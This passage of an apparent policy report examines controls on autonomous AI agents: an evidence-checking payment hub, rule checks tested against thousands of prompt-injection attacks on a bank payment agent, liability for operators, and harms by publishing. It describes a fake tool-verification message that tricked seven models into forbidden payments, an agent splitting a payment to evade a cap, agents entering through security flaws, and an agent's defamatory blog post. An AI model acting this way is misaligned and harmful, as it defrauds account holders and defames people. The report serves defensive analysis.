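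In the earlier example of a supplier who hides a command in an invoice, the agent would ask the hub to pay the wrong account. The supplier register's signed statement would give a different account, so the hub would refuse the request. The agent can't forge that statement because it doesn't have the register's signing key. None of these checks depends on which model the agent uses or who runs it.

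#### What the proof of concept demonstrated

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working example of the hub, which shows that programmers can combine existing techniques for signatures, rules and logs in this way. In the paper's software example, the hub releases new code only if automated tests pass, two people have approved the code and a security scan finds no serious flaws. The paper doesn't report any measurements, such as how many attacks the hub stops, how many legitimate requests it refuses or how much delay it adds.

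The paper describes several limits of the design. A signature proves that the warehouse system made a statement, not that the goods arrived. A fact can change between the check and the action, though short expiry times reduce this risk. An agent can also pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each pass the check. The organisation has to decide which actions need evidence, and collecting it may not be worthwhile for routine work.

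An agent can get around a payment limit by splitting the payment. In another of Forrester's examples, a company caps each transfer at $1,000, and an agent makes a $5,000 payment as five permitted transfers. Forrester describes products that prevent this by linking each payment to an invoice number and accepting that number only once. This also removes the need to count agents, because the invoice can be paid only once, however many agents try to pay it.

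#### A measured test of a simpler check

A test of a simpler payment check provides better evidence. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks against 14 models, with and without a program that compared each transfer with a list of rules before it went through. People had written the attacks for a public competition with a $6,500 prize pool, where they tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into sending money where it shouldn't.

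The most useful results come from the three levels where the rules allowed payments to some recipients but not others. Without the check, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 trials. Of those 69,297 trials, 25,370 included a successful payment, so the check was not simply refusing everything.

Because Uchibeke replayed each attack many times, the number of trials overstates the evidence. The attacks at these levels came from 790 sessions, each a single participant's attempt. At least one forbidden payment occurred in 24 sessions (3%) without the check and in none with it. The statistical upper limit on the share of sessions with a forbidden payment when the check was on was 0.38%.

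One trick accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments. Attackers pasted in a fake message that made it look as though the bank's own tool had already verified the recipient, and this worked on seven of the models. The message had no effect on the check, because the check used the actual recipient and not the conversation.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but the results are public and anyone can recalculate them. The test included no ordinary customers, so it did not measure how often the check would block an honest payment. It also provides no evidence about other actions, such as copying data. Uchibeke accepts that such checks fail if the rules are wrong or too broad, or if an agent can bypass them.

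The check described in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) depends on knowing the agent, because it reads a "passport" that lists the agent's identity and permissions and refuses any agent without a valid one. But the rule that stopped most of the forbidden payments concerned only the recipient, so a bank could apply it to every instruction on an account, including those from people.

#### The compliant subset

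Oswal and Cadeddu object that lists of agents reach only "the compliant subset", but the same objection applies to most of their own system. It checks an agent's identity, decides whether the agent may act and records the result only if the agent contacts it. They therefore also want a search for unknown agents.

Salfeld-Nebgen's hub also waits for the agent to make contact, but only the hub can authorise a payment, so an agent that doesn't contact it can't pay. In Oswal and Cadeddu's description, the system returns its decision to the agent, which then either proceeds or stops. If an unknown agent has its own bank password, it can pay without contacting the system.

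The hub has the same weakness if the company leaves another way to pay. The company needs a complete list of the routes to its bank account, such as the banking website, old API keys and the finance director's phone. That list is still much easier to compile than a list of every agent, because the bank can say which credentials it accepts.

A hub would have some of the drawbacks that Oswal and Cadeddu report for their own system. Every check adds delay, and the system has to refuse requests when it fails, so an outage stops all the work that depends on it. A company might accept these drawbacks for large payments but not for every email.

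### Liability for the person behind the agent

If nobody prevents the harm, a court can order the person who runs or benefits from the agent to pay for it. The threat of paying may also make that person more careful. Liability does not require access to the agent, but the victim has to find a defendant, prove that the defendant is legally responsible, and hope the defendant can pay.

#### Proving responsibility

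Responsibility is easiest to establish for contracts. If a company's agent places an order within the scope of its task, the order binds the company, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), courts will probably hold the user responsible for errors in a contract that ChatGPT drafted, because the user controls how the draft is used.

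Negligence is harder to prove. Under UK law, the victim has to show that the user owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm and loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) identifies foreseeability as the main difficulty, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction. A user who asks an agent to contact customers can foresee that it will email them, but perhaps not that it will threaten them. According to the paper, these claims should become easier to prove as the dangers of agents become better known.

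Liability is even harder to assign when agents create other agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that existing rules for holding one party liable for another's actions fail in these cases, because the agent's independent steps leave too little evidence of what the person knew or intended. Under the paper's proposal, a developer whose design hides the additional agents from the user could not escape liability by pointing out that the user failed to stop them.

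Victims might sue the developer instead. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal grounds: product liability, for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it made unfairly at others' expense. The paper finds no established legal doctrine for failures of autonomous agents.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, producers are liable for defects even if they were not careless, including defects that arise as a system learns after its release. If a producer withholds court-ordered technical evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. This presumption helps victims who can't inspect the agent, provided there is a producer to sue.

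Jurors may also shift blame onto the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault for harms involving generative AI. In one case, about a leaked manuscript, 39.6% of the responses gave some fault to the AI system. In a second phase, part of the blame first given to AI systems moved to the victim or the user, even after the researchers adjusted for a proportional redistribution. A victim given more of the fault would receive less money where courts reduce damages by the victim's share.

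#### Finding someone who can pay

A simple calculation shows how much an operator has to fear from a lawsuit. Let p be the chance that the victim finds the operator, q the chance of then winning the case, H the harm, and W the most the operator can pay. Then:

expected cost to the operator = p × q × the smaller of H and W

The table uses invented values for an agent that does €100,000 of harm.

| Operator | p | q | W | Expected cost |
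|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose employee runs the agent | 90% | 60% | Over €100,000 | €54,000 |
| Stranger with few assets | 50% | 60% | €20,000 | €6,000 |
| Anonymous operator with few assets | 1% | 60% | €20,000 | €120 |

The company has a good reason to prevent the harm, while the anonymous operator has almost none. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers compulsory insurance and a deposit that the agent would forfeit, and recommends relying on the operator's liability until these are available. If insurance covered the full €100,000, a victim of the stranger's agent would receive €30,000 on average instead of €6,000, but a victim of the anonymous operator would still receive only €600. Somebody would also have to refuse uninsured agents, which would again require registration.

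#### Lower liability for visible agents

Chan and colleagues suggest that courts consider identifiers and similar measures when deciding an operator's liability, and they cite two US precedents. Under HIPAA, the health privacy law, regulators can reduce fines or audits for organisations that follow standards. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shielding companies that follow good security practice from private lawsuits.

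Lower liability in exchange for adding an identifier would appeal mainly to operators whom victims could find anyway. If an identifier halved the company's liability, its expected cost would fall from €54,000 to €27,000. For the anonymous operator, an identifier might raise the chance of being found from 1% to 90%. Even half the damages, €50,000, would be more than this person can pay, so the expected cost would rise from €120 to €10,800. Even a complete shield from liability would save the anonymous operator only €120, and it would leave the victim without a claim.

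Such a discount could still be worthwhile if it persuaded many honest operators to keep good records. But victims would recover less from the operators most able to pay.

### Insiders, strangers and unknown operators

| | Employee's agent | Known stranger's agent | Agent with no identifiable operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | Limits the agent to what the employee can reach | Keeps it out unless it has a login, a stolen credential or a security flaw to exploit | Same as for a known stranger |
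| Evidence checks | Stop actions without evidence, unless the employee can falsify it | Stop actions without evidence | Same as for a known stranger |
| Liability | Strong if the employer is responsible and can pay | Depends on proof, assets and whether a court can reach the stranger | Fails unless someone traces the operator |

An employee who can mark goods as delivered could help an agent pay a false invoice, so at least one piece of evidence should come from a source the employee can't control. Narrow access also helps in the third email setting, because an employee who can open only 200 records can't copy 40,000 to a private computer.

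Technical controls work equally well whether or not anyone knows who operates the agent. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents before it knew whose they were. But those agents had got in through security flaws, and a permission or payment rule constrains an agent only while the software that enforces it works correctly.

### Harm through open channels

All these controls protect a guarded system or compensate a victim who can show a loss. They do much less when an agent causes harm by publishing or persuading, because anyone may publish a blog post without supplying evidence first. Matplotlib's maintainers could reject code from the agent MJ Rathbun, but they could not stop it from publishing a blog post about Shambaugh.

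Shambaugh was at least an identifiable victim, and defamation law exists for such cases. Even with a named defendant, he might have struggled to prove who was to blame. The operator's usual instructions were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. A court might treat a deliberate attack very differently from a failure to supervise.

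Other harms have no obvious victim. If agents post thousands of misleading comments before an election, each reader may be only slightly misinformed, and nobody has a loss worth suing over. A website could demand proof of every claim before publishing a comment, but this would silence people as well as agents.

The hub still checks a protected action when an agent persuades a person to take it. For example, if an agent phones a clerk and talks them into paying a false invoice, the payment still has to get past the hub. The hub has nothing to check if the agent only persuades the clerk to believe a rumour about a colleague.
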